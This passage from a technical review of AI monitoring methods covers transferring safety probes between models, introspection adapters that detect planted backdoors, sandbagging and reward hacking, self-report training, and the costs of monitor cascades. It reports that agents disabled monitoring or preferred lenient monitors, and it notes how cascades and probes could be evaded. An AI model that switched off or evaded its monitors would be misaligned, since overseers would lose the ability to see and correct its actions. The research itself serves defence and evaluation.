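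Transfer is harder still when the data changes along with the model. Among the original six models, a probe developed on BeaverTails and applied to another model's Toxic-chat replies had an AUROC of 0.651, while a probe moved from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.796. This difference may arise because the Toxic-chat texts were further from the BeaverTails anchors than the BeaverTails texts were from the Toxic-chat anchors. Mixing anchors from both datasets did not raise the average.

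Moved probes were less sensitive to a change in the wording of the questions. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the multiple-choice prompt, AUROC for finding the correct option fell by 0.111 on average for ordinary probes and by 0.081 for anchored probes on the same model. For moved probes it changed by only 0.011. They suggest that the best probes for a single model may rely on features that work only for that model and prompt, but one kind of rewording is too little evidence to show this.

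### Anchored probes after an update

Anchors also partly protect probes against ordinary updates. In the refusal fine-tuning experiments described earlier, standard probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on average. Anchored probes that combined six layers lost 0.001 to 0.042, even though they still used the old model's anchor activations. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model sometimes increased the losses.

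The benefit may come more from combining layers than from using angles. On Qwen2.5-7B, single-layer anchored probes lost up to 0.130, more than the standard probes did. In this experiment, Bakker and Louizos did not include a standard probe that combined the six layers, so their results can't separate the two effects.

### Learning a map between two models

Another approach is to fit a map that converts the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, as Duan did to repair probes after fine-tuning. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for models of different sizes. They fitted one linear map in each direction between a layer of the small model and a layer of the large one, using both models' activations on the same unlabeled general internet text. Training minimized the squared difference between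 mapped and real activations, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original.

If h is an activation in the new model, the map gives hP + b. An old probe with weights w and constant c then computes

s = (hP + b) · w + c = h · (Pw) + (b · w + c).

This is a linear probe on the new model, with weights Pw and a new constant. Once a developer has fitted the map, the moved probe takes no more compute to run than any other linear probe, and less than computing hundreds of angles.

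Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m on eight text classification tasks. The moved probes were about as accurate as probes fitted directly to the larger model. They also moved steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Vectors that made one Gemma 2 model answer in another language worked well on a different size of Gemma 2 for some languages and poorly for others.

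The maps preserve only part of what the models compute. When Chen and colleagues fed mapped activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma into the later layers of the 9-billion-parameter one, the larger model's prediction loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28. A probe can still work despite such errors if they mostly preserve its direction. All the model pairs they tested came from a single family and shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so the study does not show that the method works between models from different companies.

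*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved safety probes for five targets, including toxicity and jailbreaks, from Qwen-2.5-7B to three other Qwen models and Mistral-7B. The maps again used activations from both models on the same unlabelled texts. In a comparison with probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the new model, the moved probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 and often did as well or better.

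For Qwen-14B, which has a width of 5,120, increasing the unlabelled data from about 5,000 rows of activations to 76,000 raised the average AUROC from 0.763 to 0.873. With only about as many rows as dimensions, a linear map can fit its training data almost perfectly without learning a relationship that holds for other texts. Unlabelled text is easy to obtain, so needing more of it is a smaller obstacle than needing labels, but the amount required is much larger than 300 or 600 anchors.

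A third design shares most of the monitor across models and learns a small converter for each one. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) presents ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector that treats a model's activations like an image, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. According to Bakker and Louizos, each language model has its own linear adapter, which feeds a vision transformer (a network designed for images) that all the models share. Developers train the shared part on labelled activations from several models and datasets.

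Bakker and Louizos also describe work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) on transferring interventions between models. These interventions change a model's activations to alter its behaviour. The transfer method fits a mapping for each pair of models.

| Method | What developers fit for a new model | What they reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored probe | Nothing | The anchor texts and the probe |
| Model stitching | Linear maps between the old and new models | The probe or steering vector |
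| ACT-ViT | A linear adapter | The vision transformer |
| Moved interventions | A mapping from the old model to the new one | The intervention |

Anchors are the simplest option because they require no fitting. For the same reason, unlike a fitted linear map, they cannot correct for stretched coordinates like those in the toy example. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports higher scores than those of the anchored safety probes, but the tasks differ, and Bakker and Louizos did not test a fitted map on their own tasks. Comparing the two methods on the same models and data would be easy and would help companies choose between them.

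### Is a good average enough for deployment?

An average AUROC of 0.85 shows that different models arrange some safety-relevant information in similar ways, but a particular probe may still fail on a particular new model. On BeaverTails, the anchored probe from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.829 on Mistral-7B, but the one from Mistral-7B scored 0.429 on Llama-3.1-8B. Calibration is meant to avoid source models whose probes transfer this badly, and it raised the BeaverTails average from 0.811 to 0.864. It can't help when every available probe fails, as on Llama-3.2-3B.

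Bakker and Louizos also could not find a way to predict failures without labels. They measured how similar the distances between anchors were in two models, which a company could do before deployment. The rank correlation between this similarity and the average AUROC of the moved probes was only 0.146, and the data are compatible with no relationship.

At a 10% false-positive rate, anchored probes on their own models caught 82.0% of the unsafe replies on BeaverTails and 65.9% on Toxic-chat. After calibrated transfer, they caught 63.5% and 53.0%. These figures are rough because some models produced only a few unsafe replies per test.

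A false alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for most services, and Bakker and Louizos do not report recall at rates of 1% or below, where recall would be lower. Using the probe as the first stage of a cascade would make the false alarms easier to handle, but the second monitor would never receive the cases the probe misses. With a recall of 63.5%, about 36 of every 100 harmful cases would get through, however good the second monitor was.

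The company would also have to set a new threshold, because scores can shift between models, as they did when Bakker and Louizos moved small neural networks instead of linear probes. When they scaled the angles using averages from the old model, the networks had AUROCs of only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Using averages from the new model's anchors raised these to 0.765 and 0.780. Linear probes kept their AUROC without this correction, but their false-positive rate could still change, as it did in Shire and Kim's updated models. Resetting the threshold on harmless traffic would not show how many harmful cases the probe misses.

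The safety labels are another reason for caution, because they came from Llama Guard, which reads only text and already works on any model's replies. A moved probe that reproduces Llama Guard's verdicts could save money, but so far it offers no other advantage. None of these experiments took a probe for something the text does not reveal, such as a well-hidden leak, and moved it between separately trained models. The closest task was predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, where results ranged from excellent to useless depending on the new model.

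A company therefore needs labelled cases from its new model before it relies on a probe from its old one. The number depends mainly on how precisely it wants to know the error rates. It could also use some of these cases to fit a new probe, so reusing the old one may save less work than it seems to. The old probe is most useful in the first days after a switch, when the company has few labelled cases. The company can run it alongside a text monitor then, and include the replies it flags among the first that people label.

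## Giving a new model the ability to report itself

When a company replaces its model, the new one has no self-report training. The company can repeat the training or attach trained weights from a related model. If it only trains its current model further, the old training may last. Researchers have good evidence that repeating the training works, mixed evidence on attaching weights, and very little on whether self-reporting survives later training.

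### Repeating the recipe

Lee and colleagues trained three models to call `report_scheming()`, two from OpenAI and one from Google. Their study shows which parts of the recipe a developer can keep:

| Part of the recipe | What a new model needs |
|---|---|
| 45 training environments with side tasks | The same ones |
| Code and data pipeline, both public | The same ones |
| About 400 pairs of trajectories | New runs by the new model |
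| Labels on harmful tool calls | New labels for those runs |
| Fine-tuning | A new training run |
| 15 test environments | The same ones, with new runs |

Most of the design work carries over, but the trajectories do not, because Lee and colleagues trained each model mostly on its own text.

Collecting new runs could be difficult if the new model usually refuses to pursue a hidden side task, because the recipe requires examples of the model doing so. The developer would then have to make many more attempts or use runs from a model that complies more often.

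The recipe also worked less well for GPT-4.1 mini than for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 mini had reported the same share of its successful attacks as GPT-4.1 did, its rate of undetected attacks would have been about 3.5% (33 × 6/56) instead of 14%.

Size may not be the only reason for such differences, because the models also had different training runs, and Gemini was fine-tuned through a different company's service. A developer can't assume that a new model will do as well as GPT-4.1 just because the training method is the same.

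The school questions used in self-report fine-tuning (SRFT) are easier to reuse, since they don't depend on one model's runs. But the new model has to know the answers, because Li and colleagues found that the method depends on admissions that match what the model believes. If a small model believes that cell death caused by injury is called "apoptosis", training it to call that answer false teaches it to contradict its belief. The developer should first test the new model on the 385 questions and replace the ones it gets wrong.

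Training a model to report itself requires permission to fine-tune it. Li and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's public interface did not allow fine-tuning, so customers could question Claude but could not train it to confess. At best, people can train a model to report itself only if they control its weights or have access to a fine-tuning service.

### One adapter for many versions of a model

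A company may have dozens of fine-tuned versions of one base model, and repeating self-report training for each would be tedious. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter that works on many versions. The adapter makes a model describe habits it learned in fine-tuning, such as playing down fire risks. It could warn the company that a new version tends to hide attachments, but it could not report a particular leak, such as the agent sending the price list this morning.

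Shenoy and colleagues built 682 fine-tuned models with known habits:

| Category | Models | Example of a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the topic |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest house |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
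| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a cautious medical expert |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages emotional dependence, with harmless quirks as a distraction |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers some questions correctly only if given a password |

Let M be the base model, Δᵢ the weights that give version i its habit, and A the shared adapter. Training changes only A, to reduce the average of

−log p(description of habit i | question, M + Δᵢ + A).

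The questions are general, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. The same A has to produce a different answer for each version, so it can't succeed by memorizing one description and has to draw on the effects of Δᵢ.

A second training stage discourages reports of habits the model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues ran the adapter on models they had held back and had a judge score its descriptions from 1 to 10. They then trained it to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least 2 points lower.

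They tested the adapter on versions of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers' methods had produced:

| Test models | Result with the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models from AuditBench, trained to hide a harmful habit and deny it | An investigating agent found the habit in 59% of attempts | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 models trained to answer harmful requests in cipher | One of five guesses was right in 57.8% of attempts | None given |
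| 1 model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system | Admitted 16 of 52 habits | 2 without the adapter |
| 2 models trained to do deliberately badly on tests | 33.0% of answers described such behaviour | 15.8% for similar AuditBench models |

The AuditBench result is good evidence that the adapter works beyond its own training set, because the AuditBench models had learned to deny their habits. But the agent made ten guesses per attempt, and the adapter's 6-point lead over the next-best tool is modest for a method that requires hundreds of specially trained models.

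The other results are less convincing. With the adapter, the cipher models reported that they complied with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. The reward-exploiting model never reported that it was pursuing a high reward score, the goal behind all 52 habits.

False reports are the biggest problem. The adapter tends to report habits from its training set in models that don't have them. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B as a control, so their results do not show how often the adapter would report harmful habits in a harmless version. Adding the benign roles to the mix of training models reduced the average rate of correct reports on harmful AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, apparently because it biased the adapter toward reporting harmless habits. An adapter biased toward reporting harmful habits will detect more of them, but will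 probably also report them in more harmless models.

Results also depend on the base model. With Qwen3 models, the adapter correctly described 37.7% of new habits from familiar categories at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. But on AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model reached only about 10%, even with more varied training data.

### When the adapter meets an unfamiliar version

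*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested a released adapter on eight new versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden habit and one without. It asked 100 questions about each model, took five answers to each question, and counted a hit if any of the five described the target behaviour. This measure is lenient, since 41% of the questions would count as hits if each answer had an independent 10% chance of being right.

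Even so, the adapter averaged only 39%, with results from 0% to 100%. For the model that inserts French phrases, changing only the LoRA fine-tuning settings took the adapter from near-perfect to almost useless. The habit was the same, so the adapter must depend on how the model learned the habit. Like a stale probe, an adapter can fail because of a seemingly irrelevant change to the model it monitors.

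The failing adapter was misleading rather than silent. For two of the models whose habits it almost never identified, at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other habit. A company would have to investigate each of these claims or learn to ignore the adapter.

These tests used habits that researchers had planted on purpose. In practice, a company is more likely to damage a model's safety by accident, for instance by training it on ordinary customer dialogues. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested this kind of accidental change with 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

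They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and a judge rated its compliance from 1 to 5. The shift in a category is the fine-tuned model's average rating minus the base model's. If the average for malware rises from 1.8 to 2.6, the shift is +0.8 and the model has become riskier. They then trained introspection adapters to report these shifts. Besides the standard design, they tried one that separately processes the base model's output and the change made by fine-tuning.

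The following figures show how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier":

| Test | Base model | Always giving the most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3 | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma3 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | Qwen3 | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
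| | Gemma3 | 45.0% | 64.7% | 60.9% | 61.2% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen3 | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| | Gemma3 | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The last two rows are closest to what a company would face with a newly fine-tuned model and an unexpected kind of damage. Both the probe and the standard adapter were less accurate there than a baseline of always giving the most common answer. The new design clearly beat that baseline on Qwen3 but was only 0.9 points better on Gemma3.

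The probe was also about as good as the adapters at judging familiar models. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these classification scores do not show that adapters have a practical advantage. However, an adapter can describe in words what changed. In their tests of written reports, both adapter designs did much better than the fine-tuned models on their own.

### Moving an adapter to another base model

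The adapters in these studies ran on versions of the base model they were trained for. Successful transfers of a reporting adapter to a different base model are hard to find, and there is a reason to expect that moving an adapter is harder than moving a probe.

Suppose a simplified adapter reads an activation h and adds hAB to it, where A and B are its two thin matrices. If a second model's activations are the first model's rotated by Q, the adapter has to add hABQ to hQ. It therefore needs the matrices QᵀA and BQ, since

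(hQ)(QᵀA)(BQ) = hABQ.

An adapter needs a correction for both what it reads and what it writes, while a probe needs one only for what it reads. Because the model runs its remaining layers on the adapter's output, small errors in the correction could do more damage, as they did when Chen and colleagues passed mapped activations from one Gemma 2 model into another. Real adapters also change parts of the model that use other coordinates.

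Repeating the recipe avoids this problem. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Llama and Qwen models, and Yoshida and colleagues did so for Qwen and Gemma. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* goes further and trains a new adapter for every fine-tuned version, using that version's own training data. The method has three steps:

1. Run up to 500 of the fine-tuning examples and the same number of ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model.
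2. Subtract the average activation for the ordinary prompts from the average for the fine-tuning examples. The result is a direction that represents the learned behaviour.
3. Train an adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. An extra penalty stops the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, instead of describing it.

This raised the average hit rate on the eight Qwen3-14B models from 39% to 66% and cut the share of answers that described a false habit from 59% to 29%, which is still high. On four of the tasks, the method averaged a 62% hit rate with Gemma-4-12B-it, compared with 65% with Qwen. That is a good result for reusing the recipe on another model.

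The adapter's reports might reflect its training data rather than what the model learned. To check this, the study applied the method to five checkpoints from the training of the French-switching model. The hit rate stayed at or below 8% until the model had mostly learned to switch languages, then rose above 50%. The data were the same throughout, so the reports must depend partly on the model.

The method requires the fine-tuning data, which a company has for its own versions but usually not for a model it downloads. Like a probe, it also requires access to activations, even though its output is plain English.

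### Whether self-reporting lasts

Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim ran existing probes on many updated models, but comparable tests of trained self-reports are hard to find. The closest is the arithmetic experiment by Feng and colleagues, in which the effect of later reinforcement learning varied widely between runs. However, it tested whether small models admitted failure, not whether a large agent reported covert misbehaviour.

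Two related findings give conflicting evidence on whether self-reporting would survive further training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors, behaviours tied to a rare trigger, survived safety training. A call to `report_scheming()` is also a specific action tied to a condition, so it might last just as well. But Yoshida and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened a model's refusals.

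Self-reporting seems more comparable to refusal than to a backdoor. A model has to recognize harm to refuse or to report itself, whereas a backdoor can depend on a fixed string of text. A backdoor may also survive because safety training rarely includes its trigger. Self-reporting could survive for the same reason if later training contains no covert misbehaviour, but then the developer would see no sign during training if the reports weakened.

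A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping the self-report ability in a separate adapter and attaching it after each update. Later training then can't overwrite the adapter's weights, but it can still change the activations they depend on, as happened with the French phrases. OpenAI's approach of mixing confessions into ordinary training also helps, as long as every later stage includes them.

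### How much models report without training

How much training a new model needs depends partly on what it already does. In the study of untrained reporting described earlier, Golchin and Wetter measured this existing behaviour in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6. They call a model's willingness to make itself monitorable and to stay monitored its monitorability disposition. Reporting misbehaviour switched monitoring on, and the models could also switch it off.

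Under every condition, the system instructions asked for reports of misbehaviour, but the pressure to use the tools varied:

| Condition | Reports as a share of cases that deserved one |
|---|---|
| Tools optional | About 16% |
| At least one tool call required | About 87% |
| Evaluation tied to using a tool | About 147% |

The 87% is an average over very different models. With one AI monitor and one human monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from no reports to about 22%. gpt-oss-120b reported misbehaviour in about 72% of cases, though only 57% warranted a report. If it made at most one report per case, it falsely reported at least 15 of every 43 clean cases, a false positive rate of about 35% or more. Pressure made the model report more often but did not make it good at identifying which cases to report.

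A model could also easily meet the requirement by switching monitoring off, because that counted as a tool call. In a further test, Golchin and Wetter blocked each model's first two calls to the tool it tried first. With two monitors available, DeepSeek-V4-Pro disabled monitoring in 47% of runs, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%.

Models that did report usually chose the AI monitor over the human one and gave efficiency as the reason, although the tool descriptions did not mention it. When the choice included junior, senior and lead human monitors, most reports went to the AI or the junior monitor and almost none to the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models preferred lenient monitors. Alternatively, the models may have reserved senior staff for serious problems, since they rated nearly all their misbehaviour as minor. In either case, a company should offer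 a single reporting tool, decide for itself who reads the reports, and give the agent no way to switch monitoring off.

The 16% figure may understate how willing models are to report serious misbehaviour. A model could reasonably consider it helpful to tailor advice to a user's age, and a model that disagreed with GPT-5's verdicts would look unwilling to report.

The study suggests that a developer can't rely on instructions or incentives alone. Training has to teach a new model when to stay silent as well as when to report, so harmless runs are as important as harmful ones. The developer should also measure how often the new model reports itself before training, because a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro may need more training than one that already reports some of its misbehaviour.

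The amount of training needed may still be small. Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer of Qwen3-14B did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter on every layer. Adding one fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. They conclude that the model already has most of the information and that training mainly brings it out. If this also holds for covert misbehaviour by agents, the roughly 400 pairs that Lee and colleagues used are a sensible starting point for a new model. The developer can then add pairs until more of them stop reducing unreported attacks in environments the model has not seen.

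## What each monitor costs to run and to maintain

A company pays once to design a monitor, again for each new model, and a small amount for every request. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published figures on what probes cost to run. Comparable figures for trained self-reports are hard to find, so their cost has to be estimated.

### What each request adds

A probe multiplies its weights by activations that the model has already computed. In a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, a linear probe that reads every layer needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use this comparison to argue that a probe adds effectively no computation.

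Other papers give different ratios. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes are over 10,000 times cheaper than the language models they tested, and McKenzie and colleagues report a ratio of about a million. The ratio depends on how many layers the probe reads and how large the text monitor is. The difference hardly matters for a budget, because a monitor that adds either 0.01% or 0.0001% to the cost of a request is nearly free.

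These figures assume that the server can pass the activations to the probe without overhead. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured the delay from this step on an agent model with 7 billion parameters. Copying one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. The probe loses this advantage if it runs on a different model from the agent, as in *AgentDecept*, because the second model then has to process the whole transcript.

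A tool-call report needs no separate pass through a model. The company adds a description of `report_scheming()` to the prompt, and the agent writes a short call when it has something to report. If the description takes 100 tokens and the rest of the prompt takes 10,000, the input grows by 1%.

A confession takes more compute because the model writes a second output. If an answer has 500 tokens and the confession has 250, the model writes 50% more text. After an agent run in which the model wrote 20,000 tokens, the same confession adds only 1.25%. Interviewing the model with ten questions would multiply either figure.

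A text monitor has to reread text that the model it checks has already processed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the service by about 25%. A monitor as capable as the model it checks could double the cost.

| Monitor | Extra work on each request | Added computing cost |
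|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small calculation on existing activations | Close to zero |
| Tool-call report | A tool description, and a short call when the agent reports | Probably about 1% or less |
| Confession | A second output | Depends on its length |
| Smaller text monitor | A second model reads the text | About 25% in the Claude example |
| Comparably capable text monitor | A second model reads the text | About 100% |

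### How a cascade saves money

If the first stage of a cascade costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of requests, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

Because harmful requests are so rare, f, the share of all requests that the first stage passes on, is almost equal to the share of harmless requests it passes on. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the model and passes on 5% of requests to a text monitor that costs as much as the model. The cascade then adds 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 100% for the text monitor alone.

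Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tested cheap monitors on prompts about biological weapons, after training them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. A probe with a moving average did about as well as a separate classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the model. A classifier that shares all but its last layer with the model did about as well as a separate one that costs 25% as much as the model. Using either as a first stage reduced the cost of the full system more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The costs they assign to the probe and the shared classifier are illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of Claude.

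They also warn that nobody had attacked these classifiers directly. The attacks in their test set came from people trying to defeat other classifiers on other Claude models. An attacker who knows about a cascade only has to get the first stage to classify a prompt as harmless, since the second stage will then never process it. A probe may also be easier to evade than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack.

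### Two thresholds

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues built can skip the expensive stage at both ends of the scale. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and treats a request with probe score s as follows:

- If s ≤ τ₁, the request passes.
- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, a language model decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the cascade flags the request.

Suppose τ₁ is 0.1 and τ₂ is 0.95. Of 10,000 requests, 9,680 score at most 0.1, 300 fall in between, and 20 score at least 0.95. The language model reads only the 300, so the cascade costs about 3% as much as running the language model on every request, if the requests are equally long. Lowering τ₁ gives the language model a chance to catch attacks that the probe would have let through, and raising τ₂ gives it a chance to clear false alarms, but both changes raise the cost because the language model reads more requests.

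The threshold search starts with a cascade that sends every request to the language model. It then moves requests to the probe from the two ends of the scale, always taking the step that adds the fewest errors for each language model call avoided. Some steps remove errors, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. The most accurate cascade therefore uses the language model on only some requests. It also needs no randomness, which is useful because an attacker could repeat a request until a random rule let it through.

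A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, for what appears to be the same cascade. If requests were equally long, either share would cost more than 1/50 of what Flash alone costs, so the 1/50 figure may refer to a different pair of thresholds. The error bars of most of the cascades overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

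McKenzie and colleagues use another rule, which sends the requests with probe scores closest to the median to the language model and averages the two models' scores. One such cascade matched the performance of a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters while running that model on only 40% of cases. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. In ordinary traffic, nearly all requests are harmless and those near the median are clearly harmless, so a company using this rule instead of fixed thresholds would be paying to check the wrong ones.

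### A probe cascade on real traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained monitors that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. The first, from the previous generation, checks prompts and answers separately. The second, an exchange classifier, reads them together, which makes it harder to hide a harmful answer in coded language. The other two are cascades, whose first stage is a small language model in one and a probe in the other.

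| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with a probe uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. The factor of 8 follows from the cost formula. Without a probe, the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a second-stage check. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average is 0.055, or about an eighth as much.

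The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the cost of running the original Constitutional Classifiers, not of running Claude. Those classifiers added 23% to the cost of running Claude, so the new monitor adds 0.8% (3.5% of 23%). Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* gives a similar figure, putting the additional computing cost at about 1%.

Unlike the 2025 study, this one includes direct attacks. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the cascade that includes a probe, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence that a monitor can stay robust with a first stage that uses little compute, but weaker evidence that this system is the most robust of the four. With only one serious weakness found, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the 0.019 measured for the last generation.

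The final decision in this cascade uses a weighted average of the two stages' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe therefore improves the final decision, in addition to making the first one with little compute.

### What each release costs

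A new model brings a different set of costs, and here the two methods differ much more:

| Step | Probe | Self-report training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Run labelled texts through the new model | Run the new model in the training environments and label its harmful tool calls |
| Fitting | Fit a small classifier | Fine-tune the model |
| Threshold | Set it on harmless cases | None for a tool call |
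| Test of the monitor | Measure recall and false positives | Measure recall and false positives |
| Test of the model | None | Check its abilities, refusals and other monitors |

The Gemini probes needed 3,175 labelled prompts. If the prompts average 1,000 tokens, the model has a width of 4,096 and each number takes 2 bytes, the activations of one layer fill about 26 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving such activations to disk, which let them train probes on much smaller machines than the model needs and made 100 training runs for each design feasible. A probe that reads 46 layers would need 1.2 terabytes for the same prompts, so recomputing the activations during training is more practical.

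Training a probe on long texts is much more expensive. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 8 gigabytes per layer under the same assumptions, so three of them need almost as much space as the whole set of short prompts. In the Gemini experiments, the data no longer fitted in the memory of the training hardware, and moving it in and out made training 22 times as expensive. A company would pay this cost again each time it refitted the probe, and many times while comparing designs. Probes that take a maximum over the text avoid most of this cost because they can be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

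Self-report training needs fewer examples, about 400 pairs per model, but each is a whole agent run. It also changes the product, which is the larger difference. Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons not to train the main model to act as its own safety classifier: possible side effects on its performance, less freedom to fix the monitor later, and a more complicated training process. These reasons apply equally to self-reports. If the monitor raises too many false alarms, the company can replace a probe without changing the model, but it has to fine-tune and test a self-reporting model again.

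The added cost of retesting depends on when the self-report training happens. A developer that tests every new model anyway can do this training first and test the result once. It would still need to run some tests on a version without the training to find out whether the training caused a problem. A company that fine-tunes a finished model bought from someone else has to pay for all the tests itself.

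Keeping the self-report in a separate adapter avoids most of this, but it makes every request more expensive because the adapter has to write a report on each answer.

### What access each monitor needs

The cheapest monitor may not be available to the company that wants it:

| Access to the model | Monitors the company can use |
|---|---|
| Text only | Text monitors and untrained self-reports |
| A fine-tuning service | Also trained self-reports |
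| Activations | Also probes |

Usually, only the developer or someone running an open model has access to activations. A customer of a closed model may benefit from the developer's own probes but can't add one to detect leaked price lists. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the customer could train the model to report such leaks, so self-report training can be more practical even where a probe would be cheaper. Someone with access only to the model's text can run a probe only through the replay method from *AgentDecept*.

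### How many harmless cases a test needs

Every new release also needs evidence that the monitor rarely raises false alarms. Suppose a company tests n independent harmless cases and sees no alarm. If the true false-positive rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the company needs this probability to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

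| False-positive rate to rule out | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Testing for a false-alarm rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. A single false alarm during the test raises the number needed for a 1% rate from 299 to 473. A company should collect more than the minimum, because even a monitor with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 299 cases.

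The same formula applies to setting a threshold. If a company sets the threshold at the highest score among 59 independent harmless cases, it can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future harmless cases will score higher. Gao tried to set thresholds this way for probes on several kinds of task, including ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent uses customer-management software through a browser. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on that benchmark, but only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold, too few to support even a 10% limit on false positives. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms, so reporting a false-positive rate of 0% would have been misleading.

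Repeated runs of the same task did not count as separate test cases, because a task that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger others. Each test case also has to match the unit the company reviews, such as a single check or a whole run. If a run includes ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, 40.1% of harmless runs would be flagged. Keeping the rate for the whole run at 1% requires a rate of about 0.1% per check. Certifying each check separately at that rate would take roughly ten times as many independent test cases as certifying whole runs at 1%.

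Even with enough harmless cases to set a threshold, a monitor can exceed its intended false-positive rate if later traffic looks different. Gao set thresholds on 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions planted in tool results. Thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 18.7% to 20.0% of new ones. Gao calculates that so many false alarms would be very unlikely if both sets of cases had come from the same distribution. A low false-positive rate also doesn't show that a monitor is useful. One probe on this benchmark had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant for a 5% false-positive rate.

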